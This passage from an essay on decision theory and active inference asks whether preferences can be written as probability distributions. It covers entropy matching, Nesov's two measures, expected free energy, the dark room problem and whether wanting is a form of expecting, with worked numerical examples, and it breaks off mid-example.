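Matching also conflicts with another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, Independence. If someone is indifferent between two options, Independence requires him to remain indifferent when we mix each of them with the same third option in the same proportions. Suppose the man doesn't care whether his tea comes in a red cup or a blue one. If we mix each option half and half with a blue cup, the first becomes a coin flip between red and blue, and the second is still a blue cup. Independence requires him to be indifferent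 between these too, but a man who matches prefers the coin flip because it has more entropy. So no assignment of utilities to drinks and cups can reproduce his choices in the standard way. This doesn't prove that he is irrational, since the Stanford Encyclopedia describes well-known cases in which people violate Independence without seeming irrational.

Ortega and Braun interpret the entropy term in a way that makes it much less strange. In their theory, p describes how often a decision-maker with limited resources chooses each option. Working out which option is best takes effort. Someone with savings to invest can read about the alternatives and ask at the bank, but he can't do this for ever, and the more he wants to improve on his initial habits, the more effort he needs. If we measure this effort by T times the divergence between his final choice probabilities and his initial ones, the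 best compromise between utility and effort multiplies each initial probability by exp(U(o)/T). A high temperature then means that thinking takes a lot of effort.

This is a reasonable account of why people sometimes choose worse options, but it doesn't justify using the random vending machine. The man already knows what both machines do, so choosing the unreliable one saves him no thought. In Ortega and Braun's theory, randomness comes from the decision-maker's imperfect choosing, not from a preference for random outcomes.

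Lowering the temperature reduces the difference between matching and maximising. For utilities of 2, 1 and 0:

| T | p for tea, coffee, hot water | Expected utility of matching p | Divergence of certain tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.320 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.851 | 0.143 |
| 0.25 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 1.981 | 0.018 |

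With three outcomes, entropy can't exceed ln 3, which is about 1.1. So a man who matches can disagree with a man who maximises only about lotteries whose expected utilities differ by less than 1.1 × T, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, they would disagree only about lotteries whose expected utilities were almost equal, differing by less than about 0.011.

As T goes to 0, Ortega and Braun note, all the probability goes to the best outcome, or is spread evenly over the best ones if several are tied. Coffee and hot water then both have a probability of 0, so the distribution no longer shows that the man prefers coffee, and it can't be used to choose between them if the tea runs out. A distribution that contains his whole utility function has to put some weight on outcomes he doesn't want, which makes it a bad target.

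The better way to use p is to go back to scoring outcomes. The surprisal of an outcome is −ln p(o), which is large when p(o) is small. The expected surprisal of an act equals its entropy plus its divergence, so it is 0.408 for the machine that always dispenses tea and 0.832 for the random one. If the man minimises expected surprisal, he therefore chooses the tea machine, as he would if he maximised expected utility. Active inference uses a related but more complicated quantity called expected free energy. But "surprisal" is an odd name for what he is minimising. If he knew that the tea machine had broken and would dispense only hot water, the hot water would have a high surprisal but wouldn't surprise him.

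### Nesov's two measures

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested a different conversion in 2009. It starts from an agent's predictions instead of replacing her utilities with a separate target. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes x, each with a positive probability p(x) and a utility u(x). An act corresponds to the set of outcomes in which the agent performs it. The expected utility of any such set A is the average utility of its members, weighted by their probabilities:

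EU(A) = [sum of p(x) × u(x) over A] / [sum of p(x) over A]

Now define q(x) = p(x) × u(x), and write P(A) and Q(A) for the sums of p and q over A. The formula becomes

EU(A) = Q(A)/P(A)

With finitely many outcomes, we can add a constant to make every utility positive and then rescale so that the values of q add up to 1. These steps make q a probability distribution too, without changing the agent's preferences. Nesov called q "shouldness".

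In the heater example, the woman's lowest utility was −2, so adding 3 makes all her utilities positive. To give each outcome a probability, we also need the probability that she gets up, which we'll assume is one half.

| Outcome | p | Utility plus 3 | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets up, warm | 0.45 | 11 | 0.660 |
| Gets up, cold | 0.05 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Stays put, warm | 0.10 | 13 | 0.173 |
| Stays put, cold | 0.40 | 3 | 0.160 |

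Getting up has a Q of 2/3 and a P of 1/2, so its ratio is 4/3. Staying put has a ratio of 2/3. She gets up, as before. If she had been less likely to get up, both ratios would have been different but their order would have been the same. (Some philosophers doubt that people can sensibly assign probabilities to acts they are still deciding about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi made this objection, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary.)

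When the woman learns something, she updates p and q in the same way: she removes the outcomes that her evidence excludes and rescales the rest. But q is neither a forecast nor a target. It puts 0.160 on staying put and being cold only because that outcome is so likely. To find how much she likes an outcome, we have to divide its q by its p.

Once we fix P, there are some orderings of events that no choice of Q can reproduce. Nesov showed this with three outcomes, a, b and c. An example from *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) makes his argument easy to follow. Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may accept it, ask for a revision or reject it, and she likes these results in that order. One piece of news is more desirable to her than another if she would be happier to learn it. Would she rather hear that the journal has either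 accepted or rejected her paper, or that it has either asked for a revision or rejected it?

If all three results are equally likely, Eve must prefer hearing "accepted or rejected" to hearing "revision or rejection". Both give her an even chance of rejection, and acceptance is better than revision. This holds for any utilities that rank the results in the right order. But suppose acceptance has a probability of 0.1, revision 0.5 and rejection 0.4, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0. Then "accepted or rejected" probably means rejected, and its expected utility is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The expected utility of "revision or rejection" is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so she would rather hear that. In Nesov's own example, a has a probability of 0 for simplicity, b and c have 1/2 each, and the values of q are 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The ratio is then 1/2 for "a or c" and 3/4 for "b or c", although a is still the best outcome.

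So if P treats the three results as equally likely, no choice of Q will describe an Eve who prefers acceptance to revision but also prefers "revision or rejection" to "acceptance or rejection". Her ordering of events depends on her probabilities as well as her utilities.

### Moving preference into probability

Although P can't be just anything, it isn't completely fixed either. Nesov pointed out that we can blend p and q without changing any preference. Let

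p′ = αp + (1−α)q
q′ = βp + (1−β)q

where α and β lie between 0 and 1. Write R for the original ratio Q(A)/P(A). Dividing the top and bottom of the new ratio by P(A) gives

Q′(A)/P′(A) = [β + (1−β)R] / [α + (1−α)R]

The slope of this expression with respect to R has the same sign as α(1−β) − β(1−α), which simplifies to α − β. If α is greater than β, the new ratio rises whenever the old one does, so the new pair ranks every event exactly as the old pair did. (If we arrange the coefficients as p′ = αp + (1−β)q and q′ = (1−α)p + βq, the condition becomes α + β > 1.)

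Suppose α = 1/2 and β = 0, so that p′ is the average of p and q while q stays the same. The ratios become 8/7 for getting up and 4/5 for staying put, and the woman still gets up. But her apparent beliefs have changed. According to p′, the heater works about 95 percent of the time instead of 90, and she has a 33 percent chance of warming up under the blanket instead of 20. Her apparent utilities have changed too. Originally, getting up changed her utility by 2 whether she ended up warm or cold. In the new description, the difference between the two warm outcomes is less than a quarter of the difference between the two cold ones.

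We can therefore describe her either as a realist who cares a lot about the best outcomes or as an optimist who cares less about them. Samet and Schmeidler prove a general version of this result. When two probability-utility pairs represent the same ordering of events, the pair with more optimistic probabilities has utilities that give less relative weight to improvements near the top, which they call more "content" utilities.

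*Probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post, presents the same result geometrically, using an idea from Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow on a graph, with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, and better events have steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change which are steepest, as long as they all stay on the right-hand side of the graph. In the post's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller should go left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, he should still go left, but going left is now evidence that he is in Right World, raising the probability of that to about three quarters.

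A commenter asked how a traveller's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. The post's author agreed that the correlation was weird but thought it followed from the theory. Another commenter raised an objection that seems to me more serious, that any ordering can be written as a ratio, and calling the denominator a "probability" doesn't make it one.

 

The label proves nothing about belief. But P and Q must both be additive over mutually exclusive events, and many preference orderings can't meet that condition.

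In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preference orderings can be represented by such a ratio. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences over propositions, including propositions about their own acts. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their separate desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker developed the underlying mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), whose title describes the same kind of ratio as Nesov's. According to Samet and Schmeidler, the logician Kurt Gödel suggested to Jeffrey how different pairs of probabilities and utilities that represent the same preferences are related.

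Extra assumptions can narrow the choice to a single pair. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a LessWrong post that defends Jeffrey and Bolker's approach, mentions two: utilities without limits, or separate judgements about which of two events is more probable. The second amounts to asking the woman what she expects as well as what she prefers.

In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, people choose between acts that lead to different outcomes in different states of the world. If their preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, which seemed to avoid the problem. But Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this uniqueness depends on the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

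Suppose the woman is indifferent between winning £10 if there is a frost tonight and winning £10 if there isn't. By Savage's convention, she thinks a frost has a probability of 1/2. But she may think that its probability is only 1/3 and that money would be worth twice as much to her in a frost, because her parents would need a plumber. She would still be indifferent, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. Karni shows that we can always multiply the probability of each state by any positive factor, divide the utilities in that state by the same factor and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, without changing any preference between acts. Savage's axioms require her to prefer £10 to nothing whether or not there is a frost, but she does so on either description.

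A commenter under *Probability is real and value is complex* gives a similar example from finance. Traders often price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine a forecast with investors' aversion to risk. This gives the same prices as treating the forecast and the risk aversion separately.

Karni doesn't conclude that beliefs are a fiction. He thinks the difference can matter in practice, since an insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities to a customer may offer the wrong policy when new information arrives. His own theory asks people to choose between plans for what to do after various observations, and those richer choices do determine a unique probability. So his point is only that the choices in Savage's theory can't separate belief from desire.

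### What a single distribution leaves out

The format claim is true, with some restrictions. If there are finitely many outcomes and none is infinitely bad, the exponential rule turns any utility function into a probability distribution that contains the same information. But the distribution can't choose an act without help. In the exponential form, the expected utility of an act a is

T × Σ r(o | a) × ln p(o) + T × ln Z

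which contains both a prediction distribution r and a preference distribution p. Nesov's ratio contains P and Q. Blending his two measures changes how much of the woman's preference appears in each, but one measure alone never fixes the ratio.

Being able to convert utility functions to probability distributions and back doesn't show which is more basic, just as with inches and centimetres. A commenter under *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* observed that the theorems in this area are circular, since they derive probabilities from preferences, expected utilities from probabilities and preferences, and preferences from expected utilities.

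## How does active inference encode a goal as a prediction?

Active inference gives an agent the two distributions it needs to make a choice, one for what it predicts and one for what it prefers. It also explains how the agent perceives its surroundings and plans several steps ahead. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed the theory, which now has several versions. *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, by Noor Sajid and colleagues, presents the most common version for situations with a finite number of states and time steps.

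### From a model to a choice

Suppose the woman's mountain cabin has a fireplace and a pile of logs that may be dry or damp. She can't see which, so the dampness of the wood is a hidden state, written s. An observation, written o, is what she perceives.

She starts with a generative model, which has three parts. P(s) is the probability she initially gives each state, say 0.5 each for a dry log and a damp one. P(o|s) is the probability of each observation in each state. A dry log feels light with probability 0.9, and a damp one with probability 0.3. The third part is the probability of each later state after a given action. A fire of dry wood will warm the room with probability 0.95, and a fire of damp wood with probability 0.35.

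Next comes belief updating. She picks up a log and it feels light. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the wood is dry rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In a large model this calculation takes too long, so the agent works with an approximate distribution, Q(s), and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

F = Σ Q(s) × ln(Q(s)/P(o,s)) = D(Q(s)‖P(s|o)) − ln P(o)

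Here P(o,s) is P(o|s) × P(s), P(s|o) is the exact answer from Bayes' rule, and D is the KL divergence. The divergence shrinks to 0 as Q approaches the exact answer. The last term, the surprisal of the observation, does not depend on Q. If the woman still thought dry and damp equally likely after lifting the log, F would be 0.655. Moving to 0.75 lowers it to 0.511, which is the surprisal of a light log. So far she has only updated her belief about the log, and her preferences have played no part.

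A policy, π, is a sequence of actions. She considers two, staying under her blanket and lighting the fire, and works out the observations she would expect under each, Q(o|π). We'll assume that she feels warm whenever the room is warm and cold whenever it is cold, and that staying under the blanket gives her a 0.2 chance of feeling warm. Lighting the fire then gives her a 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8 chance.

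She scores each policy by its expected free energy:

G(π) = D(Q(o|π)‖P(o|C)) + Σ Q(s|π) × H(P(o|s))

C stands for her preferences, and P(o|C) is her preference distribution, which in this example puts 0.9 on feeling warm and 0.1 on feeling cold. Q(s|π) is the probability of each future state under the policy, and H is entropy. The first term, called risk, is the divergence of the observations she predicts from the ones she prefers. The second, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable her observations would be even if she knew the state of the world. It is 0 here, because her feelings follow the temperature of the room exactly. That leaves the risks:

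Stay put: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363
Light the fire: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Finally, each policy gets a probability proportional to exp(−γ × G(π)), where γ is a positive number called precision. With γ at 1, she lights the fire with probability 0.79. With γ at 4, the probability is 0.995. (The full theory also takes into account how well each policy explains what she has observed so far, which makes no difference before she has acted.)

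To see what ambiguity does, suppose the cabin also has an old stove. It always brings the room to the same lukewarm temperature, at which she feels warm 80 percent of the time. The stove gives her the same chance of feeling warm as the fire, so its risk is also 0.044. But its ambiguity is 0.500, for a total of 0.545. If she had to choose between the two at a precision of 1, she would light the fire with probability 0.62.

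We can see why by rewriting expected free energy as the expected surprisal of her observations under the preference distribution minus the information she expects to gain about hidden states. The expected surprisal is 0.545 for both the fire and the stove. With the fire, feeling warm or cold tells her whether the room has heated up, so her expected information gain is 0.500. With the stove, she knows the room's temperature in advance and learns nothing. Supporters of active inference regard this built-in incentive to explore as one of its main attractions, because designers of other learning agents often have to add a separate bonus for exploring.

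### Three figures for warmth

The example contains three different probabilities of feeling warm. Her preference distribution assigns it 0.9. Her prediction if she lights the fire is 0.8. Her overall prediction, which averages over what she might do, is 0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.67. Only the last two are forecasts, and a friend who knew the cabin and her habits could make the same ones.

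Active inference researchers describe the division in similar terms. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) specifies an agent by a "prediction model" and a "preference model". The models share some parts, such as the probabilities of observations in each state, but only the prediction model depends on the agent's actions. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes risk as the contrast between how things are and "how they should be for the agent".

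Sajid and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has a model of its environment but no preference among outcomes. They simulated a frozen lake with nine squares, one holding a Frisbee and another a hole. An agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee and nothing for falling in the hole. One agent's preference distribution made the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole, and it averaged 99.9. Another agent had the same model of the lake but a flat preference distribution, and it averaged 50. It still acted to learn where the Frisbee was, but it could learn that equally well by finding the hole.

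Active inference calls a goal a prediction partly because its final step turns the scores into probabilities of policies, which the theory treats as the agent's expectations about its own behaviour. Sajid and colleagues argue for this by contradiction. If an agent that minimises free energy expected to follow policies that don't, it would infer that it was following such a policy and go on to do so, and so it wouldn't minimise free energy after all. They concede that the argument doesn't determine how to define expected free energy. In the cabin, the woman's prediction that she will light the fire results from comparing a forecast with a preference. It can't replace the preference, because without the 0.9 she would have no reason to make that prediction rather than the opposite one.

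### What protects the goal from evidence?

If the preference for warmth were an ordinary belief about how often she feels warm, experience should change it. We can model such a belief by counting nights. Suppose she starts as if she had already lived through nine warm nights and one cold one, so the probability of warmth is 9/10. After forty cold nights, it falls to 9/50, or 0.18.

With that as her preference distribution, staying put has a risk of 0.001 and lighting the fire has a risk of 0.911. At a precision of 1, she now leaves the fire unlit with probability 0.71. Forty nights of cold have given her a mild preference for being cold. For a goal to last long enough to be useful, something must prevent this kind of change, and active inference has three ways to do so.

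The usual answer is to fix the preference distribution. The modeller sets it in advance, and the agent updates its beliefs about firewood and rooms but not this distribution. Torresan and colleagues say that, with some exceptions, active inference agents can't learn what they should do. Fixing the distribution protects the goal completely, but it also means that one of the agent's "predictions" follows a different rule from the others. A theory that reduces goals to predictions has to explain where that rule comes from.

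Evolution is probably the best explanation of why some of a living thing's predictions resist evidence. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* suggests that natural selection has given animals some prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. Animals that got used to being thirsty died, so the survivors were the ones that kept "expecting" water. This explanation doesn't mention what anyone wants, as the reduction requires. It works less well for goals that people acquire. The woman wasn't born hoping that her parents' pipes would survive the frost, and she can't have learned to hope so by counting how often pipes survive.

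The second answer is precision, meaning how firmly a "stubborn" prediction resists evidence. (The precision γ is a different quantity. It only determines how consistently she chooses the better policy and does not protect the preference.) In the counting model, a more precise preference starts from a larger count of imaginary nights. If she begins with 9,000 warm nights and 1,000 cold ones, forty cold nights lower the probability of a warm night only from 0.9 to 0.896. Lowering it to 0.18 would take forty thousand cold nights, or about 110 years.

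High precision will therefore keep a goal stable for a lifetime, but it can't be what makes something a goal. The woman's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is also extremely precise, yet she does nothing to make it rise. A goal can also have low precision, since someone can want a thing and be easily talked out of wanting it.

The third answer is to let preferences change. Sajid and colleagues tried this on the frozen lake. They started the agent with a count of 1 for every outcome, so that it preferred nothing in particular, and raised an outcome's count each time the agent observed it. In some runs the agent fell into the hole first. Since it couldn't climb out until the episode ended, it observed the hole again and again and came to prefer it. In the paper's words, the agent concludes that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In other runs it found the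 Frisbee first and came to prefer that. When the agent had to learn about the lake at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success because, under their definition, an agent does well if it settles into a consistent way of behaving. Active inference comes closest here to making a preference an ordinary belief, since the preference is a record of what has happened. People sometimes come to like what they are used to, and the model may describe some of those cases. But it also implies that a person who has gone hungry for long enough will seek out hunger. A modeller could avoid this by fixing the preferences about food and temperature and letting only the others vary, but would then again have to explain what makes the fixed ones special.

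### The dark room

If the brain tries to minimise surprise, it seems that people should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in one. According to the review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently revived this objection. He argues that since dark rooms have limited appeal, perception and action must have some further purpose.

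Friston, the computer scientist Chris Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) by pointing out that surprise is relative to a model. An animal whose model predicts that it will move about, eat and meet other animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same point in symbols by distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from H[S|m], the long-run surprise of those states given the agent's model m. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark even though a human doesn't.

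Suppose the cabin has a cellar where the woman is certain to feel cold. Her observations there would have an entropy of 0, against 0.500 if she lights the fire, so she would go to the cellar if she wanted her experience to be as predictable as possible. But relative to her preference distribution, feeling cold has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. That is also the cellar's expected free energy, and it is worse than the 1.363 for staying under the blanket. The mathematics therefore gives the answer that Friston, Thornton and Clark say it does.

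In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that this answer deprives the theory of much of its explanatory power. According to this answer, people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave. A theorist could give the same kind of explanation for anything else people do, such as giving money to charity or going to a party, and it would always fit.

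The objection is strongest for people who have good reason to expect the dark. A prisoner who has spent a year in an unlit cell can predict tomorrow's darkness with near certainty, and she still wants to get out. "She expects light" is false as a description of her forecast and true only of her preference distribution, where it just means that she would prefer light. The reply to the dark room problem succeeds because active inference has a preference distribution as well as a prediction distribution, so a theory with only forecasts couldn't use that reply.

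Still, Sun and Firestone's charge doesn't make active inference empty. A researcher can find out independently that human bodies stay close to 37°C, write that into the preference distribution, and test whether the model predicts when people will shiver or put on a coat. Expected utility theory has much the same problem. An economist who can choose any utility function after seeing what someone did can explain any choice, so testing the theory requires measuring preferences in one setting and using them to predict choices in another.

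### How the preferences get into the model

Bayesian inference works from observations already made. The woman feels that a log is light and infers that the wood is probably dry. She hasn't yet felt the warmth of the fire, so she can't reason from it in the same way. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, examine several solutions to this problem and argue that first principles don't determine which one to choose.

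One method is to draw an outcome at random from the preference distribution, assume that it has happened, and infer which action probably led to it. This method ignores what is possible. If a woman in a snowbound cabin would most like to be on a beach, she will usually draw the beach, and then has to infer which of her available actions best explains her being there. A second method, control as inference, adds an imaginary event called success, which is more probable when the outcome is more desirable. The agent assumes that it will succeed and infers what it must have done. An outcome then strongly affects the inference only if it is both desirable and achievable.

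Active inference builds an agent's preferences into the function that its beliefs have to fit. The most popular version does this through expected free energy, while a later version directly multiplies the model's probabilities by the preference distribution. Gottwald and Braun show that the later version is a special case of control as inference. In their simulations of simple grid worlds, the proposals produced very different behaviour.

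The two versions can disagree even in the cabin example. Suppose the woman can choose between the fire, which warms her with probability 0.8, and another that always does. The direct version weights each fire by its chance of success, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so she leans towards the reliable one, choosing it with probability 0.55. On the popular version, the reliable fire has an expected free energy of 0.105, and the other has a lower one of 0.044. She therefore leans very slightly towards the fire that sometimes leaves her cold, just as matching made her refuse a heater that never fails. Gottwald and Braun ask whether an agent should match its desired distribution or whether it is enough to act so that desirable outcomes are likely, and someone who wants to be warm surely wants the second.

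(Sajid and colleagues accept that consistency with a distribution differs from maximising reward. As before, a sharper preference distribution would remove the oddity.)

Gottwald and Braun's other main criticism is of the claim that perception and action minimise the same quantity. In ordinary variational inference, the agent adjusts its beliefs Q to fit a fixed target. But expected free energy is itself calculated from Q, so the target changes whenever the agent's beliefs do. Most papers on active inference deal with this by minimising one free energy for perception and another for action. Gottwald and Braun object that this separation is a design choice and doesn't follow from the mathematics of variational free energy. If they are right, the shared formula is weaker evidence than it seems that wanting and believing are the same kind of process.

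### Is expected utility a special case?

Some supporters claim that active inference includes expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice, as a special case. Da Costa and colleagues write that it "englobes" the theory's principles, and *Active Inference*, the 2026 paper on agency in AI systems, says that it subsumes expected utility maximisation. Their argument starts from the second way of writing expected free energy. If we leave out the information gain, an agent minimises expected surprisal under its preference distribution, which amounts to maximising expected utility.

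Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tests this claim on examples that its supporters have used. In the first, an agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. A reward worth 1 is in the left or right arm, with equal probability, and the other arm holds a punishment worth −1. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can also use its first move to visit a cue that shows where the reward is. According to a 2022 chapter by Sajid, Da Costa, Parr and Friston, an agent that maximises expected utility does badly because it doesn't care about information. Kuhn replies that it only has to compare whole plans:

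Guess an arm: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0
Visit the cue, then collect the reward: 1

It visits the cue. An expected utility maximiser doesn't value information for its own sake, but it will seek information that helps it choose.

In the second version, from Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can correct a mistake. If it guesses, it has an even chance of ending with 2 or 0 after two moves. If it visits the cue first, it gets 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between the two options. They consider this a shortcoming because a sensible agent would avoid the gamble. But economists have long modelled such caution with utility functions that rise ever more slowly as reward grows. If utility is the square root of reward, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 and the cue is worth 1, so the agent visits the cue first.

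Kuhn also gives an example where active inference looks like the less cautious theory. A paraglider can climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 0.6 chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high, with a 0.4 chance. If he fails, he ends up in the chasm between them, at height 0. The expected height is 0.6 km for both climbs, and their outcomes have the same entropy. So an active inference agent whose preferences are taken directly from the heights is indifferent, while a paraglider with the square-root utility function prefers the lower mountain.

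This last result depends on how we construct the preference distribution. If we build it from the square roots of the heights, the active inference agent prefers the lower mountain too. Kuhn considers this but suspects that utility functions that differ between agents don't fit the physicalist outlook behind active inference. Yet Sajid and colleagues explicitly say that how rewarding an outcome is may vary between creatures, so their account allows the paraglider to be cautious.

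Kuhn then uses Ortega and Braun's account of decision-makers with limited resources to look for the exact relation between the theories. He treats the distribution that such a decision-maker would arrive at as a preference distribution, and assumes that it doesn't depend on the action. When the agent can observe the state of the world directly, the resulting rule is the same as active inference's. When it can't, the two rules differ by exactly the ambiguity term. The bounded decision-maker would be indifferent between the woman's fire and her lukewarm stove, whereas an active inference agent would prefer the fire.

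So plain expected utility is not strictly a special case of active inference, because an active inference agent can't switch off its interest in information by changing its preferences. It can, however, make that interest negligible. The information available in a simple choice has an upper limit, so if all the differences between log preferences are large enough, the preferences almost entirely determine the choice. On the frozen lake, for example, Sajid and colleagues gave an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner equivalent rewards for the Frisbee and penalties for the hole, and the two agents scored 99.5 and 99.8 respectively.

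Active inference did much better, 98.9 against 64.4, when the Frisbee and the hole kept swapping places. But its model already included the possibility of a swap, while the other agent had to relearn the reward's location each time. The authors acknowledge that a learner with further design choices might have done as well. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of a good world model than for a particular way of representing goals.

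### Four ways to write down one goal

In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues compared four shapes of preference distribution, saying that researchers had paid little attention to how the shape affects an agent. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. The agents always knew where they were but had to learn where each action led. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reach the goal.

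A "hard" preference distribution put nearly all its probability on one square, while a "soft" one also gave some to nearby squares. Some agents had a single distribution for the whole journey. Others used goal shaping, in which a different distribution for each step marked out a route through intermediate squares. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes.

| Preference distribution | Result |
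|---|---|
| Hard, with a route | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with a route | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, without a route | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% succeeding in most episodes |
| Hard, without a route | A smaller drop, but slightly fewer successes overall |

As expected, agents that were given a route did better, but they learned less about the grid. Agents without a route eventually discovered all six paths and might have coped better if one had become blocked. Without a route, the type of goal made little difference, as agents reached the goal 14.2 percent of the time with hard goals and 15 percent with soft goals. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, of which agents could spend at most a fifth at the goal.

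Agents without a route often gave good scores to sequences of moves that don't reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the way risk is measured, since a vague prediction diverges less from a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference distribution puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a four-step path to the goal is certain to be on the wrong square for the first three steps, so the path's total risk is 3 × 4.605 + 0.083 = 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried another four-step sequence and thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares at each step, that sequence's risk is only 1.906 per step, or 7.6 in total. The agent therefore gives the unfamiliar sequence a better score than the path that works. If it minimised expected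 surprisal, as an expected utility maximiser would, the totals would be 13.9 for the known path and 16.4 for the unfamiliar sequence, and it would take the known path.

The agents in the experiment usually reached the goal anyway, partly because they added up the probabilities of all the sequences that began with a given move and chose the move with the highest total, rather than following the single sequence with the best score. The preference for unfamiliar sequences also helped, because it led some agents to try them and learn where they went. But mistakes matter little on a grid of only nine squares.

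Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function, and they deny that goal-directed behaviour comes from minimising free energy alone. The designer still has to decide which square the agent should reach, and small differences in how she specifies this can change the agent's behaviour.

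## Is wanting something the same kind of mental state as expecting it?

The designer of an active inference agent has to specify the agent's preferences separately from its expectations. Many defenders of active inference still think preferences and expectations are the same kind of state. If they are right, a woman who wants a warm room differs from a woman who expects one only in how firmly she holds her prediction and in what she does when it turns out to be false.

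### A mind made of predictions

The most radical version, known as the "desert landscape" view, describes the mind using only predictions, without goals, drives or rewards, as Yon and colleagues explain it. The view is appealing because a psychology without desires could share its principles with the rest of biology, since any living system, from a brain to a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings and acted to improve the model's fit.

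A theorist who wants to explain behavior with predictions alone can either deny that desires exist or hold that they are predictions. Junker and colleagues report that Friston has sometimes taken the first position and that Clark has resisted it. On Clark's account, a woman who wants tea predicts that she is already drinking it, and how strongly she wants it depends on the precision of the prediction. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a blog post, raises the possibility that general desires, such as those for play and novelty, are also disguised predictions that play and novelty will occur.

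Roman Leventov, who has defended active inference on LessWrong, wrote that goals are simply beliefs about the future. He explained to a confused commenter that he meant "belief" in the technical sense, so that a goal is a probability distribution over future observations. This is a version of the format claim. When the commenter asked why he didn't just use a utility function, Leventov answered, among other things, that real goals are almost never sharp. But a utility function needn't be sharp either, since it can assign 10 to a room at 21°C, 9 to one at 20°C and 5 to one at 17°C.

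Gordon Worley's 2019 theory goes further, describing the brain as a hierarchy of control systems. A control system, such as a thermostat, compares its input with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. In Worley's theory the set points are predictions, some of which the brain may be unable to revise. Each system sends a positive signal when its prediction error is low, a negative one when it is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information. "Good" and "bad" are our words for how these signals feel as they travel up the hierarchy. Desire is how it feels when the brain detects a large error and acts to reduce it. Worley inferred that familiar things feel good, losing them feels bad, and people who are hard to predict seem creepy. He hoped the theory would give AI researchers a precise account of human values.

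He had two main reasons for believing it. One was simplicity, because comparing an input with a set point is about the simplest thing a system can do with the input, other than ignore it. The other was introspection. Buddhist psychology teaches that every sensation comes with a positive, negative or neutral feeling, and his own meditation seemed to confirm this. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was willing to accept the report about feelings but doubted that it was much evidence about control systems. People aren't aware of most of what happens in their neural circuits, so someone whose brain was built out of small controllers might have no such feelings to report.

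### Planning for success and planning for failure

Demski's main objection was that people use predictions and desires differently. Someone who predicts A makes plans that rely on A. Someone who wants A thinks hard about the ways A might fail to happen, and acts to prevent them. Suppose Bob can't tell from Alice's remark whether she is claiming that A is true or wishing it were. He will ask her which she means, because in the first case he might plan around A and in the second he might help make it happen. He may also worry that she is thinking wishfully and has no backup plan.

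The difference matters most when something is both desirable and uncertain. Suppose the woman from the cold flat thinks there is a 10 percent chance that tonight's frost will burst her parents' pipes. A burst would lower her utility by 50 units. Driving over to drain the pipes would lower it by 2 and remove the risk.

Leave the pipes: 0.1 × 50 = 5 lost
Drain the pipes: 2 lost

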